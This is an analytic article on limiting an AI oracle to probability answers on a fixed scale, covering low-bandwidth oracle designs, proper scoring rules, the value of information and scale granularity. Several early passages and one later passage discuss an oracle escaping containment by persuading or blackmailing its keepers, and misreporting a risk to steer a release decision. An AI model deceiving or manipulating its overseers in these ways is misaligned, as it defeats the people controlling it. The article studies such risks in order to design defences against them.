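# Calibrated probabilities as the only output of an AI oracle

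## An oracle that may answer only with a probability

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. It does not send messages, move money or run code on other machines. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. A narrower version may give only one kind of answer, a probability from a short fixed scale, such as 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Someone asks how likely a drug trial is to fail, or how likely a new AI model is to cause serious harm after release, and gets a single number without reasons.

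Restricting an oracle to probabilities throws away most of what makes expert advice useful. The reason for doing so is that an oracle's answers, like a human adviser's, can influence the people who read them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) suppose that engineers have built a perfect box, so that nothing leaves the machine except what it writes on one output channel. A sufficiently knowledgeable system could still persuade its keepers to give it more control, for example by feigning benevolence or by blackmail. It could also give answers whose effects indirectly lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that this risk is hard to model, since nobody knows how capable such systems will become or how easily answers can manipulate people. They therefore assume the worst case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle gets its highest reward by escaping.

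*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered studies, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems competed with experts including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand and stood to win £1,000. Their advantage seems to have come from producing large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie an AI limited to human speed and message length. This gives some support to the idea that shorter answers would make an oracle safer, although the experiments tested conversation rather than forecasts, and a human-length message is still far longer than one number.

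Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that people consult an oracle to be influenced by what it reports, so influence alone is not a fault. He locates the danger in the oracle's freedom to choose among several defensible answers. This danger is called steering, which means choosing an answer for its effect on what readers do rather than for its accuracy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes one way the freedom to choose an answer can do harm: an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true, and free to phrase it, may pick wording that makes its prediction self-fulfilling. This is the opposite of what questions about risk require, because a good warning leads people to prevent what it warns of.

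### The low-bandwidth design

Armstrong and O'Rourke model the unrestricted oracle as a system that receives a question at the start of an episode and then picks one output from a set o₁, o₂, ..., oₙ, e. The ordinary outputs, o₁ to oₙ, end the episode. The output e leads to the oracle's escape and earns the largest reward available, so a system that maximises reward picks e whatever the question was.

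Their low-bandwidth oracle can give only answers from a list L, which the designers fix in advance and which excludes e. The oracle would still prefer e, but it cannot give that answer. Designers can build L by examining each candidate answer and removing any that might lead to escape. Alternatively, they can estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permit every message shorter than K. The second method allows far more varied answers, but it relies on an estimate of K that is hard to check without running the experiment they want to avoid. In the extreme case, L contains only "yes" and "no", and the two authors judge it highly unlikely that either word would let the oracle escape. They do not prove this, and they assume that the box itself is sound.

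The list also does part of the work of asking the question, and the reward does the rest. In one of their examples L is a list of companies, and the oracle earns

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank of the chosen company's stock over the following week. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0; with eleven companies, the third best earns 0.8. A capable system could infer from the list and the reward that its users want the best stock of the week, even if nobody spells that out.

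The reward must also be episodic, meaning that only what happens before the end of the current episode may count towards it. Otherwise the oracle could spread a plan over many answers that are harmless alone but dangerous together. The same problem arises when several oracles work on one question. *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019), a post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, requires that the oracle get its reward by the end of the episode and that nobody ask it anything further until then. A question about harm within 90 days therefore makes the oracle unavailable for 90 days, unless its designers settle the reward earlier using an estimate. Armstrong also notes that, under this design, users can no longer ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify terms.

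### Eleven answers

A probability scale fits this design unchanged. The list L becomes a list of k numbers, called a k-step scale. The usual example is the 11-step scale 0%, 10%, ..., 100%. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely answers, so one answer from a k-step scale carries at most log₂(k) bits. That limit is 1 bit for a yes-or-no oracle, 3.46 bits for the 11-step scale, and 6.66 bits for a scale in whole percentage points (101 steps). By comparison, a hundred-character message written with 26 letters and a space can carry up to 475 bits.

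The oracle conveys at most 3.46 bits per answer, and only if it uses all eleven answers equally often. If it gives 10% as its answer half the time and divides the other half evenly among the remaining ten answers, each answer carries 2.66 bits on average. If the oracle may also decline to reply, that counts as a twelfth answer and raises the maximum to 3.58 bits. If it can choose when to reply, the timing carries information as well, which is a reason to release every answer at a fixed hour.

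Numerical answers have another advantage, which the bit count doesn't measure. Before asking anything, a team can read all eleven permitted answers and write down what it would do on receiving each. It can't do this with an oracle that writes prose. The scale also removes the choice of wording that caused trouble in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, but the oracle still chooses the number.

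### Two reasons for wanting a bare number

The low-bandwidth oracle is designed out of distrust, so its designers make no claim about what the system is trying to achieve and put the safeguard outside it, in the list of permitted answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead propose a "Scientist AI" whose core component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Because the Predictor already produces a probability, no outside restriction is needed to turn its answers into numbers. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio leads the work, describes a predictor whose training never rewards it for the real-world consequences of its answers.

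Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, meaning that its outputs are calibrated, fair and non-strategic. The outputs depend on the data, the model and the prior assumptions, not on any preference about what readers will do next. An honest predictor in this sense can still be wrong. The paper contrasts its approach with older oracle research, which tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. The Scientist AI is supposed to be developed in containment and never form preferences that would need containing.

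The two approaches differ on explanations and rounding. The Predictor can return the intermediate statements that support its number, which Bengio and colleagues think makes the answer easier to inspect. In a low-bandwidth oracle, the same explanation would defeat the design by letting the system communicate more than the list of answers allows. Rounding 13.7% to 10% only loses information if the system is honest, but it is part of the protection if the system may be dishonest.

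It is unclear how far a developer can rely on honesty alone. The paper's central result bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor, but only under assumptions about the training process that an actual system would have to meet. The paper lists requirements for the first stage, which turns raw text into suitable data, but gives no finished algorithm. It also does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes from too little data or computing power. A developer who wants more assurance can always restrict a Scientist AI to a short scale and lose only some precision. A short scale limits what a hostile system can transmit, but it does not make the numbers accurate. For that, the designers need a suitable reward and a way to check the record.

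### Calibration, the Brier score and proper scoring rules

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a statement that will turn out true or false, for example "10% that this release leads to a serious security breach within 90 days". The statement has to be precise enough for someone to determine afterwards whether it was true.

An oracle is calibrated if, among the events it gives probability p, a share p happen. Suppose it gives 200 events a probability of 10%. Its 10% forecasts are calibrated if 20 of those events happen. If 50 happen, its users should read "10%" as 25%. Calibration is a property of a record of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

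The Brier score applies to single forecasts. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, defines it for a yes-or-no event as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. The score for many forecasts is the mean of their individual scores, and lower is better.

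An oracle that works for a reward needs a score it cannot improve by misreporting. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. (They treat higher scores as better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), more recent work mostly reverses the sign, so that lower scores are better, as with the Brier score.) If a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance, her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 if she reports 30%, and 0.25 if she reports 10%. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. With the same belief, she would expect a loss of 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

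For any belief p and report q, the expected Brier score works out as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second grows with the distance between the report and the forecaster's estimate, so on a scale with only a few steps the best answer is the step nearest to that estimate. An oracle that puts the risk at 13% should report 10% if that is the nearest step. The Brier score therefore suits a low-bandwidth oracle as a reward, once the designers reverse its sign so that higher is better. This calculation assumes that the report doesn't affect the event, which can be false because people read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers and act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids this problem by rewarding only answers that nobody reads.

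### A model to release or delay

AI companies now face decisions for which such a forecast would be useful. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Two months later Anthropic delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks to build stronger safeguards against misuse and unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "costly delays" the company has accepted because of its approach. Both companies weighed fairly certain losses from waiting against an uncertain harm.

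In a simplified version of that choice, a team must either release a model or delay it. Delay costs 20 and a bad release costs 100, in units that may stand for millions of dollars. Before consulting anyone, the team puts the risk of a bad release at 10%. It switches from release to delay at a risk of 20%, which is the cost of delay divided by the cost of a bad release.

| | Release would go well | Release would go badly |
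|---|---|---|
| Team releases | 0 | 100 |
| Team delays | 20 | 20 |

If the risk is p, release has an expected loss of 100p and delay has a certain loss of 20. These are equal when p is 20%, so the team delays at or above that threshold. At the prior of 10%, it expects to lose 10 by releasing and 20 by delaying, so it releases. In the table, delay is assumed to remove the danger entirely. This is optimistic, because Amodei said that Anthropic might extend its own delay if the safeguards were not ready by January.

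If the team has an oracle with an 11-step scale and trusts its number, it will release the model after an answer of 0% or 10% and delay after 20% or more. The first question is how useful the oracle is, measured by how far the team's expected loss falls below 10 if it sees the number before deciding. The second is how the oracle compares with other sources of probabilities. The team could instead consult superforecasters, people selected for their top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, or use the price in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. The third is whether the oracle could steer the decision. An oracle whose true estimate is 60% could report 10% and get the model released, because the team sees neither the true estimate nor the reasons behind the answer.

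## What one probability is worth to a decision

Choosing whether to release or delay a model has the same form as a problem meteorologists have studied for about a century. A road authority, for example, must decide each evening whether to grit the roads. Gritting costs C whatever the weather, ice on an untreated road causes a loss L, and a mild night without gritting costs nothing. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson traces this cost-loss model to the early twentieth century and uses it to examine who benefits from forecasts by the European weather centre ECMWF.

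If gritting the roads costs C and ice on ungritted roads causes a loss of L, then leaving the roads alone has an expected loss of pL, where p is the probability of ice. The authority should therefore grit when p exceeds C/L. The release team's 20% threshold follows from the same rule, with delaying the release in place of gritting. For the team's decision, p has to be the probability of harm if they release, which a forecast of harm does not always give.

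The oracle doesn't need C or L, because readers with different stakes can each compare the same probability with their own threshold. Whoever issues a yes-or-no recommendation has to choose one threshold for everybody. Richardson gives figures for ECMWF's forecasts of rain five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. With a single yes-or-no forecast, users whose ratio C/L was near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. When probability forecasts replaced the yes-or-no forecast and each user applied the right threshold, all users gained more, and a much wider range of them gained something.

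The model assumes that the team can put a number on every loss and cares only about its average loss over many decisions. If one bad release could bankrupt a company, the company would have to count that loss at more than its money value, which would lower its threshold.

### The value of seeing the number first

The value of information is the fall in expected loss from deciding after seeing the forecast instead of before. Let ℓ(p) be the expected loss of the better action when the risk is p. For the release team,

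ℓ(p) = min(100p, 20),

and the value of an oracle is ℓ(prior) minus the average of ℓ(p) over the answers that it might give.

Without an oracle, the team releases and expects to lose 10. Suppose a calibrated oracle answers 2% four times in five and 42% otherwise. These answers average 10%, as they must if the prior is right. After 2%, the team releases and expects to lose 2. After 42%, it delays and loses 20. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6, so the oracle is worth 4.4. On the 11-step scale, the same oracle would answer 0% or 40%, and the team would act the same way.

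All of the 4.4 comes from the higher answer. The team would have released even without hearing 2%, so that answer saves it nothing. One time in five the team hears 42%, and it then saves 22 by accepting a certain loss of 20 instead of an expected loss of 42.

Over 1,000 such decisions, a team without the oracle would make 100 bad releases. A team with the oracle would make 16 and delay 200 releases, 116 of which would have caused no harm. More than half of the delays would therefore look like mistakes afterwards, even though the team would have cut its losses by 44%.

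Perfect foresight sets the upper limit on an oracle's value. A team that knew each outcome in advance would delay only the 10% of releases that would go badly, losing 20 each time, or an average of 2 across all releases. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 8, and the 2%/42% oracle achieves 55% of that. An oracle that answers 5% or 15% equally often distinguishes safer releases from riskier ones, but it is worth nothing to this team because the team releases after either answer.

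The engineer Ronald Howard set out the general theory in 1966, in a paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity, and asked how much a decision maker should pay to learn it. The decision maker should pay no more than that for any real experiment or expert that would only reduce the uncertainty.

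In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract. Its own costs could be anywhere from 0 to 1 and its lowest rival's bid anywhere from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own costs would add 1/96 to that profit, while knowing the rival's bid would add 27/96. The range of the rival's bid is only twice as wide, but the information is worth 27 times as much because the company can use it to decide whether it wins the contract. Knowing both would add 29/96, more than the sum of the two separate gains. A team should therefore choose its questions to an oracle by what it could do with the answers, and it can't always value each question separately.

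Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, cites I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never has negative expected value. This follows from the shape of ℓ(p). Each action's expected loss is a straight line in p, and ℓ(p), the lowest of these lines at each p, can bend only downwards. So if the oracle's possible answers average out to the prior, spreading them apart can lower the expected loss but can't raise it.

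The proof assumes that the team draws the right conclusion from each answer. Suppose an oracle answers 5% or 25% equally often, but harm follows the second answer only 15% of the time. A team that takes the numbers at face value will delay half the time and expect to lose 12.5, which is 2.5 more than it would without the oracle. Richardson points out that users can generally correct such forecasts by relabelling them. If the team reads "25%" as 15%, it loses nothing by listening. In Levinstein's extreme example, a man called Bob is always certain of the opposite of the truth. His forecasts are as inaccurate as possible, but anyone who knows this can learn the truth every time by asking him. An oracle's readers can do the same only if its errors are stable and they have a record that reveals them.

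### Priors, stakes and further actions

An oracle's value depends on how uncertain its readers already are. To compare different priors, one has to hold the quality of the oracle's evidence fixed. The 2%/42% oracle gives its higher answer before 84% of bad releases and before 12.9% of good ones. With those two rates unchanged and a different prior, its calibrated answers would change, and so would its value:

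| Prior risk | Expected loss without an oracle | Value of this oracle | Value of perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 20% | 20 | 11.4 | 16 |
| 50% | 20 | 2.3 | 10 |

The oracle's value is highest at a prior of 20%, where the team would otherwise be indifferent between its two actions. There the oracle achieves 71% of the value of perfect foresight, which is its hit rate of 84% minus its false-alarm rate of 12.9%. Richardson derives this difference as the general maximum for a forecast with two answers. Below a prior of 3.7%, the worrying answer is too weak to make the team delay, and above 57.6%, the comforting answer is too weak to make it release. A team that is already nearly sure therefore needs much stronger evidence for a consultation to be useful.

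Larger stakes are certain to make a useful forecast more valuable only if both losses grow in proportion. Multiplying the losses from delay and from a bad release by ten leaves the threshold at 20% and raises the original oracle's value from 4.4 to 44. If only the loss from a bad release grows, the threshold falls, and the forecast can become more or less valuable. When that loss is 200, the threshold is 10% and the oracle is worth 12.8. When it is 1,000, the oracle is worth nothing, because the threshold has fallen to 2% and the team no longer gains by releasing after the lower answer. An oracle for catastrophic risks must therefore be able to show that a risk is very small, and a fairly confident "probably safe" is useless. The 5%/15% oracle, worthless in the original example, is worth 5 when a bad release would lose the team 200, because its answers lie on either side of the 10% threshold.

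A third action adds a second threshold. Suppose the team could also release the model to a few vetted customers, which costs 4 in lost sales and reduces the damage of a bad release to 40. The expected loss of this option is 4 + 40p. It is the best choice when the risk is between 6.7% and 40%. Full release is better below that range, and delay is better above it. At the prior of 10%, the team would choose the limited release and expect to lose 8.

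The 5%/15% oracle now has some value. The team releases fully after 5% and restricts access after 15%, which lowers the team's expected loss to 7.5. The value of the 2%/42% oracle falls from 4.4 to 2.4, because its answers still lead to full release or delay, while the team now has a better choice without it. More options never make a team worse off, but they can raise or lower the value of a forecast. They help most with forecasts that move the probability only a little, because a small movement is more likely to cross a threshold when there are more of them.

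### Readers with different thresholds

The designers of an oracle may not know who will use its answers, and a score based on one imagined reader's losses may not suit another reader, who would have a different threshold for acting. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) connected this problem with scoring rules. Its method includes every proper scoring rule and every simple two-action decision as special cases. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a more accessible proof under restrictive assumptions and extends the result from probabilities to estimates of other quantities. Levinstein explains what the result means for decisions.

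His method counts only avoidable losses. If a release would go badly, a team that releases loses 80 more than it had to, because delaying would still have lost it 20. If the release would go well, a team that delays loses 20 more than it had to. Dividing these avoidable losses by 100 gives 0.8 and 0.2. In general, a reader with threshold q loses 1 − q by not taking precautions against something that happens, and q by taking them against something that doesn't.

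Now let many readers with different thresholds act on the same forecast x. If the event happens, the readers who lose are those whose thresholds were above x, because they took no precautions. If it doesn't happen, those with thresholds below x lose. With a weight m(q) for the importance of each threshold, the total losses are

g₁(x) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq if the event happens,

g₀(x) = ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq if it does not.

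By Schervish's theorem, any such pair is a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if almost every threshold has positive weight. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper rule arises this way. If m(q) is 2 everywhere, the integrals are (1 − x)² and x², which together form the Brier score. A forecast of 10% followed by harm scores 0.81, which is the weighted sum of the losses of all the readers who went ahead because their thresholds were above 10%.

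So the Brier score weights every threshold from 0% to 100% equally. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by −ln x when an event given probability x happens, has m(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)) and gives far more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. In Levinstein's example, the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of a house fire matters a great deal to somebody buying insurance but barely affects the Brier score.

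Weather forecasters had found the even weighting earlier. Richardson credits Allan Murphy (1966) with showing that the Brier skill score, the proportional improvement over always forecasting the base rate, equals the overall value of the forecasts to users spread evenly over all ratios C/L. Real users are not spread evenly. Richardson lists ratios of 0.03 for raisin growers, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists and 0.125 for winter road-gritting. For forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, the Brier skill score was 0.06, but the users who benefited most got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

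The release team could err in the opposite direction by choosing the oracle with the better Brier score. Suppose a rival oracle recognises half of all bad releases with certainty. It answers 100% one time in twenty and 5.3% otherwise. Its expected Brier score is 0.047, clearly better than the 2%/42% oracle's 0.064, but it is worth 4.0 to the team, compared with 4.4 for the 2%/42% oracle. It misses half of the bad releases, and its certainty about the other half adds no value because the team would already delay at 42%.

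The Brier score is still proper, so this does not make it a bad reward. But a team choosing between oracles should calculate its own expected losses if it knows its threshold, and use a general score if it does not.

### Information and money

The designers of a low-bandwidth oracle limit its answers in bits, and in one setting bits also measure the value of those answers. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considers a gambler who receives messages about the outcomes of chance events and can bet on those outcomes at fair odds, meaning odds that match their probabilities. The maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the messages transmit information.

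Suppose such a gambler could bet on the team's release. At fair odds for a 10% risk, a stake of 1 on a bad outcome returns 10, and a stake of 1 on a good outcome returns 1.11. With no further information, the best growth rate is zero. If the gambler sees the oracle's answer first, the best strategy is to split all the money between the two outcomes in proportion to their new probabilities. If the oracle answers 42%, the gambler bets 42% of the money on a bad outcome and 58% on a good one, which multiplies the money by 4.2 if the outcome is bad and by 0.64 if it is good.

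In a student report, Verkes derives the resulting growth rate as H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is the uncertainty about the event before the message, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left after it. For an event with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An event with a 10% chance of happening has 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The oracle that answers either 2% or 42% leaves an average of 0.31 bits, so it supplies 0.16 bits, enough to increase the gambler's money by about 12% per bet over a long run. Perfect foresight would supply all 0.47 bits, enough for 38% growth per bet.

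One answer from an 11-step scale can carry 3.46 bits, but it can convey at most 0.47 bits about whether this release goes badly. A perfect oracle would need only two answers. An imperfect one uses the intermediate steps to show how strong its evidence is, which helps readers with different thresholds but doesn't raise the 0.47-bit ceiling. Any remaining variation in the answers has to come from something other than the outcome, such as differences in the evidence available each time or, in a hostile system, the oracle's own purposes.

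The team's gains do not follow the gambler's:

| Oracle's answers | Expected Brier score | Bits about the outcome | Value to the release team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% or 15% | 0.088 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2% or 42% | 0.064 | 0.16 | 4.4 |
| 5.3% or 100% | 0.047 | 0.19 | 4.0 |
| 0% or 100%, always right | 0 | 0.47 | 8 |

The gambler profits from the 5%/15% oracle and prefers the 5.3%/100% oracle to the 2%/42% one. A gambler can adjust each stake by any amount, so every change in probability is useful. The team has only two actions, so a change in probability helps only if it changes which one the team takes. In 1966, Howard made the general objection that Claude Shannon's theory of communication assigns the same amount of information to news of losing all one's savings and news of eating whale steak for supper, if the two are equally probable. A decision maker cannot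 learn which uncertainty matters from a measure built from probabilities alone. Bits limit how much an oracle's answer can transmit, but the team needs its table of losses to find out what the answer is worth.

### What the number leaves out

So far the team has known all its options and needed only p, but most decisions start with less than that. A forecast in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows what else an adviser can supply. The blogger asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and whether the US infection rate would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, charged $8 and put the chance at 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how one read the wording.

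A low-bandwidth oracle would have given only the probability. FutureSearch's system also cited 212 sources and gave four reasons for its forecast on whether the rate of colds would halve. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work on vaccines have failed. The project's plan puts commercial products at least five to seven years away, which leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use. People may not bother to use a nasal spray regularly to prevent a mild illness. The United States also doesn't routinely count colds across its population, so it might be impossible to show that the rate had halved.

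Because of the fourth reason, the other 93% includes futures in which infections fall sharply but the statistics can't prove it. A donor who wants fewer colds, and doesn't care whether anyone can verify the drop, should therefore put the chance of success above 7%, which nobody could work out from the number alone.

A reader who isn't given the reasons for a forecast also can't tell which facts it already includes. Suppose an oracle reports a 10% risk of harm to the release team, and an engineer then finds a flaw that would triple the odds of harm. If the forecast didn't account for the flaw, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9 and the risk becomes 25%, so the team should delay. If the forecast already accounted for it, the risk is still 10% and the team should release.

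Reasons can also point to a remedy. Suppose that whenever the 2%/42% oracle gives its higher answer, almost all of the danger comes from a single fault, which the team could repair for 5, reducing the risk to 2%. If the oracle named the fault, the team would expect to lose 7 in those cases instead of 20, and its average loss would fall from 5.6 to 3.0. The explanation would add 2.6 to the oracle's value of 4.4. In the forecast about colds, the doubts about nasal sprays suggest spending money on making them easier to use. The system also proposed asking for the chance of a smaller reduction, such as 25% by 2035, and for a ranking of sprays, vaccines and air cleaning by their likely effect.

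In the newsletter Telling the Future (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen argues that decision makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome. They also need to know why it is likely, what would make it more or less so, and what the alternatives are. He has a professional interest in systems that provide all this, but his complaint is about earlier forecasting practice in general. But giving reasons does not guarantee that anyone will act on a forecast. FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance to a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. The blogger who writes Astral Codex Ten, whose movement had put its money and energy into such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the system's competence.

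A team with a low-bandwidth oracle can recover some of the missing explanation by asking narrower questions. It can ask for the risk of a security breach and the risk of misuse separately, or for the risk that would remain after a particular repair. Each answer still comes from the fixed list, and the answers may be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, as in Howard's bidding problem. But the team can only ask about repairs it has already thought of, while an adviser who could write a paragraph might suggest a new one.

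## How fine the scale must be

Rounding to the 11-step scale did no harm with the 2%/42% oracle. But an oracle that puts the risk at 17% must answer 20%, and the release team then delays, for a loss of 20, when releasing had an expected loss of 17. Rounding can therefore harm decisions as well as accuracy, and the same scale may do little harm to one and a lot to the other. More steps usually help with both, but they also give a hostile oracle more room to steer, so designers need to know how few steps are enough.

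### The accuracy lost by rounding

In the formula for the expected Brier score, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², rounding affects only the second term, so it adds the square of the distance between the estimate and the answer. Suppose a calibrated oracle's estimates fall evenly between 0% and 100%, and it rounds each one to the middle of a step of width w. The distance then takes every value from 0 to w/2 equally often, and its average square is

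(2/w) ∫₀^(w/2) x² dx = w²/12.

Without rounding, this oracle's expected Brier score would be 1/6, or 0.167.

| Width of each step | Number of answers | Added to the Brier score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenths | 10 | 0.0008 | 0.5% |
| Quarters | 4 | 0.005 | 3.1% |
| Halves | 2 | 0.021 | 12.5% |
| The whole range (always 50%) | 1 | 0.083 | 50% |

The 11-step scale loses the same 0.0008 as ten equal steps. Each doubling of the number of answers adds one bit and cuts the loss to a quarter, so the first bit prevents three quarters of the accuracy loss that rounding can cause.

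The formula fails when the estimates cluster. If an oracle's estimates all lie between 0% and 5%, the 11-step scale rounds them all to 0%. The answers then convey no information, yet the Brier score worsens by less than 0.0025.

Narrow steps are also of little use if the estimates are poor. Estimates that typically miss the true probability by 10 percentage points add 0.01 to the Brier score, twelve times as much as rounding to tenths. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) tested AI systems on small artificial worlds where they could calculate the exact probability. In one case the right answer was 69%. A commercial system called Jev gave 84% when asked for the probability directly and 97% when asked to divide it between two options. Over 1,000 such pairs, Jev's two answers differed by 19 points on average, while those of another system, Kev, differed by 6. If an oracle were as inconsistent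 as Jev, differences of one percentage point between its answers would mostly reflect the wording of the question.

Some systems would not make full use of a fine scale. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that six language models, asked for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, used only 15 to 28 different values, mostly round numbers. The models were rating their own answers to test questions, so they might use the scale differently when forecasting events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites earlier research in which typical human forecasters also favoured multiples of 10%, while superforecasters were the most likely to use single percentage points.

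### Where the cuts fall

If the designers know that the release team's threshold is 20%, the oracle needs only two answers, "below 20%" and "20% or more", which take one bit. The team will make the same decision to release or delay as it would if it saw the unrounded estimate. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) makes the same point about scores based on the losses at one threshold, which treat all forecasts on the same side of it alike. With a 20% threshold, forecasts of 21% and 90% get the same score, so this kind of score is proper but not strictly proper.

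The 11-step scale uses up to 3.46 bits and still does worse for this team, because where the answers change matters more for a decision than how many there are. The scale rounds estimates between 15% and 25% to "20%", so those between 15% and 20% lead to needless delays, each with an extra loss of up to 5. With ten answers at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on, the answer would change at exactly 20% and there would be no extra loss.

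An oracle needs n + 1 possible answers to serve n different thresholds, whether they belong to one reader or to many. The team that could also release its model to a few vetted customers had thresholds of 6.7% and 40%, so it needs three answers. Four readers with thresholds of 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% could share an oracle with five answers, or 2.32 bits, without losing anything to rounding. Finer steps also preserve small advantages over a market price that rounding to tenths can hide.

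Sometimes the designers know only a range of plausible decision thresholds. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) discuss medical decisions where that range is, say, 5% to 20%. They adapt the Brier score to average losses over that range instead of over all thresholds. Designers of a scale could likewise put all their cuts between 5% and 20%.

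A threshold may also change after the oracle has answered. Suppose the team hears "20% or more" and then learns that the loss from delay will be 30 instead of 20, which raises its threshold to 30%. If the oracle's estimate was 24%, the team should now release, but it can't tell whether the estimate was 24% or 60%. It also can't ask again if the oracle must stay unused until the end of the episode.

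New evidence has a similar effect. If an engineer finds a flaw that the oracle had not accounted for and that triples the odds of harm, the team should delay whenever the original estimate was at least 7.7%. If the oracle answered only "below 20%", the team can't tell whether to delay. The 11-step scale is better, but the team would still delay by mistake when the estimate was between 5% and 7.7%.

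Multiplying rounded forecasts makes the rounding errors worse. Suppose harm requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 14%. The risk of harm is 0.27%. An oracle that can only answer in multiples of 10% would give 10% for each failure, and the team would calculate a risk of 0.1%.

*Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) covers the general problem of combining a coarse probability with later evidence. One example is a referee who remembers players only by a few categories of "dirtiness" and combines the category with an unclear view of a possible foul. With K well-chosen categories, the loss from this coarse memory shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K², much like the loss in the Brier score. In the paper's main example, going from one category to two gives the largest improvement.

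The best categories are usually unequal, narrower where estimates are common and where a small error harms the decision more. In Varshney and Varshney's worked examples, the best number to attach to a category is the average of the probabilities in it, which is also the calibrated answer. This method requires designers to know roughly how the estimates will be distributed. *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (2013) offers a more cautious method, which chooses the K groups to limit the worst-case loss.

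### Small risks and large losses

Another team might have a model that could do twenty times as much damage. Delay still means a loss of 20, but a bad release means a loss of 2,000, so the threshold is 1%. If the true risk is 2%, the 11-step scale rounds it to 0%. The team then releases the model, with an expected loss of 40 instead of the 20 it would have lost by delaying. The rounding adds only 0.0004 to the Brier score.

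The team could protect itself by remembering that "0%" means anything up to 5%. If the estimates reported as "0%" average 2.5%, the team should delay even after that answer, which is the lowest on the scale. It would then delay after every answer, including when the risk was really 0.2% and releasing would have had an expected loss of only 4. The oracle would be worth nothing to this team, because the team still couldn't distinguish a 0.2% risk from a larger one reported as "0%".

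A scale spaced by ratios keeps the distinction. Its answers might be 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, each about three times the one before. In ratio terms, 2% is closer to 3% than to 1%, so the oracle returns 3% and the team correctly delays. Adding their complements (70%, 90%, 97%, 99%, 99.7% and 99.9%) makes a scale of twelve answers, which carries at most 3.58 bits, slightly more than the 11-step scale.

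The ratio scale has no values between 30% and 70%. If estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it adds 0.0067 to the Brier score, eight times as much as the 11-step scale adds. The effect on decisions depends on the threshold. The table assumes that the oracle gives the numerically nearest answer, which minimizes its expected Brier score. The third team would lose 40 by delaying and 100 by a bad release.

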